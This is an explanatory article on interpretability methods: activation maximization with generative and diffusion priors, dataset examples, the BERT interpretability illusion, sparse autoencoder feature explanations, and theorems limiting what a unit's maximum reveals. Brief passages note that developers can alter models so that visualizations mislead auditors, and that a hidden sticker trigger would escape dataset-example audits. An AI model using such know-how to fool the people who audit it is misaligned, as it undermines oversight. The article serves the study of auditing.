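where ‖h‖ is the norm of the code and λ is 0.005. A CaffeNet image has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 pixel values, and the code has only 4,096 numbers, so each of them changes many pixels together. A small step changes the image by εJJᵀ∇f, where J holds the derivative of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. Fourier parametrization gave a step of the same form, but its matrix was invertible and every image remained within reach. Here most images are out of reach however long the search runs. That removes most of the static, along with anything else the generator can't draw.

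Nguyen and colleagues made several choices by eye. They used codes from fc6 because codes from earlier, convolutional layers produced images with repeated fragments. They also tried random combinations of λ, step size and number of steps, and kept those that produced the best-looking images. A unit's activation did not correlate with how recognizable its image was, so choosing the best-looking images did not mean choosing those with the highest activation.

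The method produced whole objects, such as a table lamp with its base and shade, where earlier pictures had shown scattered parts. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that even a classifier's last layer captures much global structure, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that classifiers often learn only distinctive details such as color or texture. This conclusion holds only if the structure came from the classifier and not the generator, which they tested in experiments described below.

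### Plug and Play Generative Networks

The pictures had little variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly all of them showed a close-up of one plant against a green background, although the photographs in that class vary much more. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by treating the search as a way of drawing samples from a probability distribution. Each step has three parts:

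new x = x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(c|x) + noise

The ε₁ term moves the search towards images that are likely in general, and the ε₂ term moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to class c. The noise keeps the search from converging on a single image. Setting ε₁ and the noise to zero gives the unconstrained search again.

Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but the step needs only the gradient of log p(x), which a denoising network can estimate. If we train a network R to remove random noise of variance σ² from images, then (R(x) − x)/σ² approximates ∇log p(x), because removing noise moves an image towards more typical ones. The best version of the method applied this idea to the code instead of the pixels. Its denoiser was the generator, which turns a code into an image, followed by CaffeNet, which turns the image back into a code.

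These networks produced more varied pictures. For a hidden unit that earlier work had called a face detector, the pictures showed human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resemble faces, including the windows of a house. But when Nguyen and colleagues increased ε₁ too far, the pictures drifted from the chosen class towards generic images.

The generator also had gaps. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network and searched for images that would produce a given sentence. The method failed to make good images of people or giraffes, which were not categories in the generator's training data. An auditor who saw only the poor giraffe might wrongly conclude that the captioning network had learned little about giraffes. (Neuroscientists have since used both generators to find images that excite cells in the brains of macaques, as the survey by Nguyen and colleagues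 reports.)

### Diffusion models

Newer methods mostly replace these generators with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. If the sampling steps add no randomness, the starting noise and the encoded text determine the image. The whole process then works as one large generator, and gradient ascent can adjust both inputs.

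Augustin and colleagues made pictures this way for four neurons that all respond to water. Each neuron responded strongly to its own pictures but not to those made for the other three, so the differences between the pictures matter to the network. However, a separate model first listed the objects in the training photographs that most activated the neuron, and the search began from a prompt naming one of them.

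*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the words of an image prompt. An earlier method, DiffExplainer, adjusted the encoded text directly, which leaves a prompt that nobody can read. In DEXTER, a language model fills the blanks in a fixed sentence, Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the gradient from the classifier changes how the language model fills the blanks. That gradient was too weak by itself, so the method also rewards the words that have given the best average activation so far. In one run for the class "patio", the words went from "head" and "book" through "window" and "house" to "courtyard", "terrace" and then "patio". The words are easy to read, but they limit the pictures to what a short prompt can describe.

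*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does without text. Its method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βf(x))

where p is the diffusion model's distribution, f is the unit's activation and β sets how strongly the unit counts. At every denoising step, the method estimates what the finished image will look like, runs the network on this estimate, and pushes the noisy image in the direction that raises the activation. The paper proves that, of all distributions with the same average activation, q departs least from p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

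The researchers tested EnergyDPS on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, using pictures that produced activations close to those of MACO's pictures. Four people rated how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92, although individual raters' averages for EnergyDPS ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. These ratings don't show where the concept came from.

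Other recent work needs no such prior: Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match statistics of real images instead.

### Separating the network from the prior

A viewer can't tell which details of these pictures came from the network and which came from the prior. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes this objection, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that a powerful prior may increase the risk of misleading pictures. The usual reply is that a network never receives most of the images a prior excludes, so little is lost by excluding them.

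Take images with two features, x₁ and x₂. Under the prior, each feature follows an independent bell curve with mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ. The unit's activation is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Leaving out constants, the search maximizes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − (x₁ − μ₁)²/(2v₁) − (x₂ − μ₂)²/(2v₂)

Setting each derivative to zero gives wᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/vᵢ, so the best input is

xᵢ* = μᵢ + vᵢwᵢ

The picture is the prior's mean plus the variance times the unit's weight. If the weights are (1, 5), the variances (4, 0.01) and the means zero, the picture is (4, 0.05). The unit weights the second feature five times as heavily as the first, yet the picture contains 80 times as much of the first, because the second feature hardly varies under the prior.

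Other combinations of weights and variances would also give the picture (4, 0.05), such as weights of (4, 0.05) with both variances equal to 1. If we knew the variances, we could divide the picture by them to recover the weights, although an error of 0.01 in the second feature would change its estimated weight by 1. We can't do this for deep networks and diffusion models, because the unit is not linear and the prior is not a bell curve.

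If both weights are zero, the result is the prior's mean. This picture looks natural but contains no information about the unit, so realism alone is not evidence that a picture explains anything. Even without any search, a prior can produce images that the classifier recognizes. When Carnemolla and colleagues typed "a picture of a tiger" into Stable Diffusion, the classifier labeled all 100 resulting images as tigers. They also compared such plain prompts with DEXTER's prompts on 30 classes. For the 15 classes labeled as depending on the object itself, the classifier recognized 86.4% of the images from plain prompts and 87.9% of those from DEXTER. For the 15 classes labeled as depending on spurious features, DEXTER's search raised the share from 43.1% to 63.0%.

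The prior can also add something the unit doesn't respond to at all. Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2016 that if the synthetic picture for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit pays attention to grass. But the generator learned from photographs, and mowers often stand on grass. When features vary together, the solution becomes

x* = μ + Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how closely the features vary together. Suppose "mower" and "grass" both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.8, and the unit's weights are (2, 0). The result is (2, 1.6). The picture contains nearly as much grass as mower, though the unit gives grass no weight.

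The photograph of a bird on a branch has the same ambiguity, and synthetic pictures were supposed to resolve it. A generative prior doesn't always bring it back. The captioning pictures in the first section came from a search through the 2016 generator, and they still showed branches without birds.

The reply to the objection also has support in the example. With weights (1, 5) and variances (4, 0.01), the variance of the unit's response across ordinary images is

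1² × 4 + 5² × 0.01 = 4.25

The first feature accounts for 4 of this 4.25, or 94%, so a picture dominated by it explains fairly well why the unit responds more to some ordinary images than to others. Without a prior, the search would follow the weights and mostly show a feature that rarely changes in practice.

As with the frequency penalty, though, the picture is misleading about small changes, because changing the second feature still has five times the effect of changing the first. If the second feature is a watermark that was rare in the prior's training data, anyone who adds the watermark to an image can change the response sharply, and the picture would give almost no sign of this. The reply therefore works for explaining ordinary behavior, if the prior resembles the inputs the network will meet, but much less well for an auditor, who often needs to know about unusual inputs. *A Distributional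 View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* concedes that a natural-image prior may miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence".

Drawing samples instead of searching for a single best image doesn't remove the problem, because with β = 1 the samples are centered on the same point, (4, 0.05). The second feature varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, so nobody would notice a shift of 0.05 in one image. But sampling makes the shift easier to measure, because the average of 100 samples has a standard error of 0.01.

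### Controls

The swapped-color test from the first section kept the prior fixed and changed the network. Nguyen and colleagues had run a broader version in 2016 with three new networks, each trained on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each class. To make the copies, they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled the quarters for one network, blurred the images for another, and swapped the color channels for the third. They then made pictures for all three networks with the same generator.

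The pictures for ordinary classes often looked coherent, sharp and naturally colored. Those for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colors or washed-out details. This is good evidence that layout, sharpness and color can come from the network, even when they conflict with the generator's training data. But the test was favorable because each network had to tell altered photographs from ordinary ones of the same object, which made the alteration a strong cue. A weaker cue might not have overcome the prior. Nguyen and colleagues also knew what to look for and judged the results by eye.

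They ran a subtler version with five classes whose pictures had not shown a complete object in a standard pose. Only 2% of the "school bus" photographs showed such a view, compared with 31% for "table lamp". They moved the standard views from each of the five classes into a separate new class and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The pictures for the new bus class showed a whole bus with wheels and windows, and those for the remaining bus class did not. Since the generator was the same for both, the difference must have come from the network.

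A network with random weights would be a stricter control, because it has learned nothing about lamps or buses. In the two-feature example, the weights (1, 5), (5, 1) and (−2, 3) give the pictures (4, 0.05), (20, 0.01) and (−8, 0.03). The pictures differ in size and sign, but all three consist almost entirely of the first feature. Anything that the pictures from many random networks share also comes from the prior, so an auditor should discount it in pictures from the trained network.

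Nguyen and colleagues came close to this when they made pictures at regular intervals while a network was training. The pictures were blurry at first and became clearer as accuracy rose, so the generator does not produce a sharp object for every network. They also trained one network on only 10% of ImageNet. It classified 20.2% of new images correctly, compared with 57.4% for the fully trained network, and its pictures looked worse but were still recognizable. With a thousand classes, 20.2% is far above chance, so this network had learned too much to substitute for a random one.

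The opposite control keeps the network and changes the prior. If the variances in the example were (0.01, 4) instead of (4, 0.01), the result would be (0.01, 20), and the two pictures would together show that the unit responds to both features. For the lawn mower, a prior trained on photographs in which mowers and grass vary independently would give (2, 0), and the grass would disappear.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports such a change of prior, from the ImageNet diffusion model to one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. One automatic score of image quality fell from 0.579 to 0.479, while another barely moved, from 6.78 to 6.74. The paper concludes that a narrow prior can distort the explanation, but the scores measure only how good the pictures look. To find out what the priors contributed, one would have to compare what the pictures of the same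 feature show under each prior.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers added a second source of guidance, which rewards images for matching a fixed text. As they strengthened it, the text-matching score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the subject of the pictures changed, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different pictures can therefore activate the same feature about equally, so a high activation doesn't show that everything in a picture contributes to it.

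Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether bias in their language and image models could carry over into the results. They started DEXTER with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The classifier assigned 76.8% of the final images to the right class, compared with 75.4% without the misleading word. This shows that the search recovers from a bad start, but it doesn't rule out bias from the prior, because Stable Diffusion was the same in both conditions and would have added the same typical backgrounds.

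Comparing guided images with unguided ones is the practical version of setting the weights to zero. For one feature, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* generated 2,000 images with EnergyDPS at each of several strengths and measured their distance from 2,000 unguided images. Two unguided sets were 0.32 apart, while the distance between guided and unguided sets was 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2 and 64.7 at 16.2. Guiding with the feature clearly changes what the diffusion model produces. But this comparison can't detect the problem in the lawn mower example, because grass that merely accompanies a mower would also become more common in the guided images.

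Editing an image can show whether a unit responds to the grass in it. If removing the grass leaves the activation unchanged, the unit isn't responding to it. Augustin and colleagues used a similar test on a neuron that earlier work had labeled as spurious for the class "fiddler crab". Starting from a real photograph of a crab, they searched for one version that raised the neuron's activation and another that lowered it, with a penalty on changes to the crab itself. The sandy background became more prominent in one version and disappeared in the other, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" differed greatly between them. Stable Diffusion still influenced how the changes looked, but both versions came from the same photograph and the same prior.

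The test of DEXTER's written reports is less precise. Carnemolla and colleagues added visual cues from each report to the plain Stable Diffusion prompt and counted how often the classifier recognized the class. The average recognition rate rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. Of the 30 classes, 20 improved, 7 stayed the same and 3 got worse. For "snorkel", adding "young individuals and sharks" raised the rate from 41% to 94%. But mentioning sharks probably makes Stable Diffusion draw more water, so the classifier may have responded to the water.

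Testing a suspected fault on real photographs can show that it is real, whichever model supplied the details in the synthetic image. Augustin and colleagues searched for synthetic images on which two classifiers disagreed. One classifier used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to match each image to a class name. The search produced images of spoons on wooden tables that CLIP labeled "wooden spoon", and of stone bridges that it labeled "steel arch bridge". Augustin and colleagues then found similar photographs in a large public collection, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. It also mislabeled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. However, this check can only confirm faults that show up in the synthetic images, so it misses any that the prior kept out.

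## Dataset examples and pictures built to match them

Dataset examples are at the far end of the spectrum of regularization. To find them, researchers run the network on every image in a dataset and sort the images by the unit's activation. The images are photographs that no penalty or generator has altered, so the network processes them as it does other photographs. But all of their content comes from the dataset, and the network determines only their order, so an auditor can learn about the unit only from which images rank high and which don't.

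### Choosing the examples

The simplest choice is to show the few dataset images that activate a channel most. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* shows nine for each channel and describes what they can miss. One channel's top nine all showed dog faces, but the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. Its synthetic pictures gave a partial hint of the flowers. Another channel's top nine were all human faces, although it also responded to cats' and lions' faces.

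Several of the top images may also be nearly identical, such as overlapping crops of one photograph. To avoid this, Görgün and colleagues cut the training images into patches, rank the patches by average activation and keep at most one from each photograph. Patches suit units that respond to a small detail because they exclude most of the scene. But a unit's response may also depend on the rest of the scene, and a patch containing only a wheel can't show whether the unit responds more strongly when the wheel is on a car.

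Researchers can also sample from the whole range of activations, and the result depends on how they divide it. Suppose a unit responds to 1,000 images, 900 with activations below 2 and 100 spread evenly between 2 and 10. If we sort the images by activation into four groups of 250 and draw five from each, only about 2 of the 20 examples will have activations above 2, so the sample will barely show what activates the unit most. If we instead divide the range from 0 to 10 into five equal intervals and draw four images from each, 16 of the 20 will be above 2. This hides how rare such images are, but printing the share of images in each interval would fix that.

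### An eye or a whole dog

However we choose dataset images, the feature that activates a unit appears alongside the things that usually occur with it. *Feature Visualization* gives three examples of units whose top images suggested that they respond to baseballs, animal faces and clouds, while synthetic images suggested that they may respond to stripes, snouts and fluffiness instead.

Suppose a unit responds only to a dark, round eye, and its activation depends on how clearly the eye is visible. In the dataset, 2,000 photographs show such an eye in a dog's face, and 20 are close-ups of an eye alone. If the eyes are equally clear in both groups, the chance that all of the top nine images show whole dog faces is

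(2,000/2,020)⁹ ≈ 0.91

A unit that responds to whole faces would give much the same nine images. A random sample of 200 of the 2,020 images would have about an 88% chance of including at least one close-up, but a larger sample wouldn't help if the dataset had no close-ups. Ranking images by a channel's average response could also keep every close-up out of the top nine, because a face has two eyes and can get twice the average response of one eye of the same size.

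Two edited photographs would show whether the unit responds to eyes or to faces. One shows the eye cut out and placed on a plain background, and the other shows the face with its eyes covered. They also test whether the unit responds to an eye only when it is part of a face.

| Image | Unit responds to an eye | Unit responds to a face, with or without eyes | Unit needs an eye in a face |
|---|---|---|---|
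| Whole dog face | high | high | high |
| Eye alone | high | low | low |
| Face with eyes covered | low | high | low |

Covering the eyes also adds an artificial patch to the image, so we should place a patch of the same size over an ear for comparison. Photographs of cats' eyes, human eyes and black buttons would then show how broadly the unit responds. Yosinski and colleagues built a tool for experiments like these that displays a network's activations live while someone covers or moves objects in front of a webcam.

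An auditor who believes that the unit detects dog faces will wrongly expect a strong response to a sleeping dog and a weak one to a close-up of an eye. A synthetic picture made with weak constraints could show an eye without a face, but a generative prior would probably add the face, as it added grass to the lawn mower.

Dataset examples also can't show a feature that the dataset doesn't contain. If a developer has trained a network to react to a small yellow sticker, and none of the auditor's photographs includes one, the sticker will not appear among the examples. The same problem occurs with language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, 15% of the features never activated.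 With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never did.

### The interpretability illusion

A clear pattern among the top examples can also come from the dataset rather than the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its last layer. They searched 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels.

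Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each source. On Quora, its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with dates and were about historical events. In the novels, they were about characters taking documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of a bag or pocket.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons (80%) and in 4 of 29 sets of random sentences (14%). On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

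Top sentences for random directions in activation space contained patterns just as often, in 27 of 33 sets (82%). A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own. This may be less of a problem in image networks. According to *Feature Visualization*, random directions often seem interpretable there too, but less often than single neurons.

Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and the four datasets occupy largely separate regions. Suppose each sentence is a point on a map and a neuron's activation is the distance east. Quora's easternmost sentences might be a cluster about songs in the north, while Wikipedia's might be a cluster about dates in the south. Both clusters activate the neuron strongly, and each looks like a clear concept, but the neuron's activation depends only on how far east they lie.

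The measurements broadly support this account. A simple classifier could distinguish most of the datasets using only BERT's representations. Top sentences also lay closer to their neighbors in BERT's space for directions where the annotators found a pattern. Unusual sentences contributed to the illusion, since the most remote 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, but it persisted without them. The annotators also introduced error, with one finding 1.6 patterns per direction and another 0.56.

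Some neurons did track something across all four datasets. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted common words in each. Within a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce across all four.

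Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. They studied a single model and no images, so it remains unclear how often the illusion occurs in image classifiers. But the advice is easy to follow. An auditor can rank a second collection of images from a different source and check whether the explanation still fits.

### Top examples or the full range

Later work on sparse autoencoders has compared strong and weak activations. Researchers hoped that each feature of an autoencoder would represent one concept, unlike neurons, which often respond to several. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe a feature of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations included references to other bridges and tourist attractions.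 A second model rated how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the feature's label, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that by these ratings the median activating text was unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues would reply that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most, and that very weak ones may mean little.

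Both points can be true. Suppose a feature activates at strength 10 on 100 texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and at strength 1 on 900 other texts. Only 10% of the texts are about the bridge, but they account for 53% of the total activation (1,000 of 1,900 units). "Golden Gate Bridge" is then a good label for the strong activations but a poor prediction of what the next activating text will contain. A commenter on the critique suggested weighting texts by activation in this way, and added that removing weak activations harms the model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones does.

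The features that matter most also do not always have the clearest meanings. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features with the largest share of total activation were systematically harder to interpret.

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects the explanation. A language model explained more than 500 features, using 40 examples for each. The examples were either the texts that activated the feature most strongly, a random sample of activating texts, or a sample from every part of the activation range. A scoring model then used each explanation to predict which of 200 texts activated the feature. Half of them did, with equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range.

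The median accuracy was 0.72 for explanations from top examples and 0.74 for both of the others, while explanations of unrelated features scored 0.51. The gap was slightly larger when the scoring model had to judge whether the right words were marked, with 0.73 for top examples and 0.77 for examples from every part of the range. Top examples did better on a third measure, based on the similarity between explanation and text. The average differences are small, but explanations from top examples were consistently worse at recognizing weak activations. They were better at ruling out texts that did not activate the feature.

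The choice can matter far more for single features. The language model described one feature, based on its top examples, as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the full range showed that the feature also responded to "buffs" and to the television character Buffy, and the explanation's accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Top examples worked better for a feature about food. They made the topic clear and gave an accuracy of 0.89, whereas the full range led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 0.54. It makes sense to write an explanation from each kind of sample and test both on new texts.

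Current practice often mixes the top-activating texts with texts from the rest of the activation range. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) combines the five top texts with five random activating ones, because the top texts were often so alike that the explanation described only their wording. *DECODE* (2026) draws five texts from each quarter of the activation range.

Even a sample from the full range contains only inputs that activate the feature, so it can't show which similar inputs don't activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's examples. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples,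 compared with 83% of real examples, so poor imitation doesn't explain the failures. Tian and colleagues had excluded about four fifths of the features they sampled, including rare ones, so the proportion that often fail to activate on similar texts may differ among the excluded features.

New inputs can also separate what activates a feature from what merely appears alongside it, as the edited dog photographs would. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that a public database had labeled as web development instructions. Texts written from this label did not activate it at all, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. *SAGE* (2025) automates such tests by having a language model propose several explanations for a feature and refine them by trying new inputs.

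### How VITAL builds a picture from examples

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, makes a synthetic picture that resembles dataset examples in the network's own activations. It works as follows:

1. Choose reference images, 50 in the main experiments. For a class, these are random training photographs with that label. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches that activate it most, one per photograph.
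2. Run the references through the network and record every channel's activations at several layers.
3. For each channel, sort each reference's activations by size, then average the lists: the smallest values with each other, the next smallest with each other, and so on.
4. Start from a random image, run it through the network and sort its activations in the same way.
5. Change the pixels to reduce the squared difference between the two sorted lists, added up over channels and layers. Small penalties on total variation and the squared norm, together with random shifts, suppress the remaining noise.
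6. Repeat from step 4, and finally fade out the areas that mattered least to the search, as MACO does.

Take a channel with four positions and two reference images, with activations (0, 6, 1, 3) and (2, 0, 8, 0). Sorted, they are (0, 1, 3, 6) and (0, 0, 2, 8), and their average is (0, 0.5, 2.5, 7). If the current picture gives (4, 1, 9, 5), its smallest value should become 0, its next smallest 0.5, and so on. The target is therefore (0.5, 0, 7, 2.5), and the loss is

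(3.5² + 1² + 2² + 2.5²)/4 ≈ 5.9

The search lowers all four values, including the highest, which falls from 9 to 7. Ordinary activation maximization would try to raise the unit's activation, often by repeating a pattern across the image. VITAL discourages this repetition because it would give the picture more high values than the references have.

Sorting also discards positions, so a picture can match the "eye" and "snout" channels while putting eyes and snouts in the wrong places, unless a later layer responds to their arrangement. This may be why Görgün and colleagues report difficulties with complex objects such as ambulances.

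For units inside the network, VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit before matching. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backward from the unit and assigns each earlier activation a share of the unit's response. In one example from Görgün and colleagues, a patch of an animal strongly activated two earlier channels, one on its ears and one on the background, but only the ears were relevant to the unit. Weighting by relevance removed most of the background from the target, and so from the picture.

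### What the picture adds to its references

VITAL matches pictures to reference images instead of maximizing activation, and its basic objective for a class doesn't include the class output. In ResNet50, the matching ends at the last block before the outputs, and the references depend on labels that people assigned. If we swapped the output weights for "tabby cat" and "ambulance", the "tabby cat" output would respond to ambulances, but VITAL would still produce a cat because the references and earlier layers would be unchanged. The picture shows how the earlier layers represent photographs labeled "tabby cat", but it can't show that the output relies on something else.

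Relevance weighting takes the network's output into account again, and Görgün and colleagues also tried it on classes. For the mushroom class "agaric", the weighted picture kept only the cap and its coloring, while the unweighted one also included the stem. They describe this as a tradeoff between how easily people can interpret a picture and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning, and they use the unweighted version as the standard for classes. An auditor would want the weighted version, because a missing stem is the kind of information that the photographs don't provide.

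For a unit inside the network, the reference patches already show what activates it. The picture condenses 50 of them into one image and drops details that the matched layers don't register. It mainly adds the relevance weighting. For the eye unit, the patches would show parts of dog faces, and a correctly weighted picture would show mostly eyes. If the attribution method wrongly gave the snout a large share of the relevance, the snout would appear in the picture too. Marking the relevant areas on the patches would provide much of the same information and keep the original photographs visible.

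Averaging can also hide variety. If 45 patches show one thing and 5 show another, the smaller group has little influence on the target. Görgün and colleagues address this by sorting 1,000 patches into clusters and making a picture for each cluster. For one channel of ResNet50, MACO's picture mixed two unrelated things, while clustering produced separate pictures of a burrito and a dog's body.

Like a generative prior, the references may supply content that doesn't come from the network. When Görgün and colleagues chose references at random, without regard to class or activation, the pictures became incoherent. Adding images from outside the class also made class pictures progressively worse. VITAL's better realism scores and higher user ratings therefore don't show how much the network contributed. One could test this by keeping a unit's reference patches but using the relevance values of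 an unrelated unit in the same layer. If the picture hardly changed, most of it would have come from the patches.

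## The mathematical limits of a maximum, and models altered to mislead

Whatever the regularizer, nearly every method so far shows inputs that activate a unit strongly. An auditor who uses such a picture to predict the unit's response to other inputs is inferring the rest of a function from its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this inference has almost no guarantee of being correct. Because the maximum reveals so little about the rest of the function, a dishonest developer can also alter a model so that its pictures mislead.

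### Two meanings of "unreliable"

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behavior on relevant test data. They then restate this as a formula. If m(u) is the picture that the method m gives for unit u, the method is unreliable when there are two units u and v with

m(u) = m(v), although u and v behave differently

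A method fails the verbal definition of reliability if a unit's picture can change while its behavior stays the same, but it fails the formula if units that behave differently can share a picture. A method that showed a gray square for every unit would be reliable by the verbal definition, since nobody could change its pictures, but unreliable by the formula. A method that gave every unit its own random pattern would be the reverse. An auditor needs a method that avoids both failures. The theorems concern the formula's failure, while altered models can show the other, with new pictures and nearly the same behavior.

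### Predicting a function from its extremes

Suppose that every pixel value and every activation lies between 0 and 1, and that the search finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activations. The auditor then knows these two inputs, x_max and x_min, and their activations, f_max and f_min. A decoder is any rule that turns this information into a prediction D(x) for every input x. It could be a formula, another network or a person's judgment.

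Proposition 1 is that one simple decoder is never wrong by more than half the range. It always predicts the midpoint, and since f(x) lies somewhere between f_min and f_max,

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

This decoder doesn't even look at the pictures.

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder D and every function f in certain broad classes, the same class contains a function f′ with the same four extremes as f, for which

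max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

Theorem 2 extends this to the easier question of whether f′(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Unless f is constant, there is again an f′ with the same extremes for which the decoder gives the wrong answer on some input.

The increasing functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x⁵⁰ on the interval from 0 to 1 show why. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a decoder receives the same information about both. At x = 0.9, however, f is 0.9 and g is about 0.005. The decoder has to make a single prediction, so it will be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of the two functions. Even a prediction of whether the value is nearer the maximum or the minimum will be wrong for one of them.

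Functions with the same extremes can also disagree on most inputs. The function h(x) = x^(1/50) has the same extremes as g, but between 0.1 and 0.9 it stays above 0.95, while g stays below 0.01. Suppose x measures how closely an image resembles a picture of a dog. Activation maximization would give the same picture for a unit that follows g and one that follows h, even though the first responds only to a nearly perfect match and the second responds to almost any image with a slight resemblance.

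### Which functions the extremes determine

Geirhos and colleagues ask how much an auditor would need to know about the function beforehand. They give the following answers for the three grades of prediction from the first section.

| What we know about the function | Exact value? | Value within a margin? | Nearer maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no | no |
| It is a neural network | no | no | no |
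| It is a neural network trained to minimize error | no | no | no |
| Its rate of change never exceeds a known limit L | no | no | only for small L |
| It consists of affine pieces | no | no | no |
| It only rises or only falls | no | no | no |
| It is convex (it curves upward, like a bowl) | no | no | no |
| It is affine, with several inputs | no | no | no |
| It is affine, with one input | yes | yes | yes |
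| It is constant | yes | yes | yes |

An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input its graph is a straight line, and two points determine a line. With two inputs the extremes are no longer enough. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and compare

0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both functions are lowest when the pixels are black and highest when they are white. If only the left pixel (x₁) is white, one function gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. An auditor can tell from the white picture that both weights are positive, but not how large they are. In their proof, Geirhos and colleagues count any two-pixel function that is lowest at black as one an auditor can recover exactly. These two functions are counterexamples, so the limit applies to slightly more functions than they state.

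A limit on the rate of change helps only if it is tight. Suppose again that the function is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With L = 1, it has to be a straight line between those points. With L = 1.2, its value at x = 0.5 has to be between 0.4 and 0.6. With L = 2, that value can be anything from 0 to 1, because the function can stay at 0 until halfway and still reach 1. For image classifiers, L is probably too large to help much, since changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can change the label.

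A "no" in the table means that no decoder is right about every input, though one may still be right about some. A convex function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 can't go above the straight line between those points, so at x = 0.2 its value is at most 0.2, clearly nearer the minimum. Convexity helps much less near the maximum. The functions x and x⁵⁰ are both convex, but they differ by almost 0.9 at x = 0.9, so any single estimate there must be wrong by nearly half the range for one of them. The theorem for convex functions guarantees only that the error is at least a quarter of the range.

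### What the theorems leave open

These are worst-case results. For each function, the proof constructs another with the same extremes, but it doesn't show that both are equally likely to occur in a trained network. Training may nearly always produce units that respond roughly in proportion to how much an image resembles the picture activation maximization generates for them. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but whether training on realistic data produces them is, in their words, an "open problem".

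The row for trained networks is also less realistic than it sounds. A network counts as trained if it minimizes the expected error on some collection of data, and the data in the proof are constructed to suit the function f. The inputs are spread evenly over all possible images, and each input x has the label 1 with probability f(x). Photographs fill only a tiny part of that space, and the proof does not model gradient descent, which is used to train real networks.

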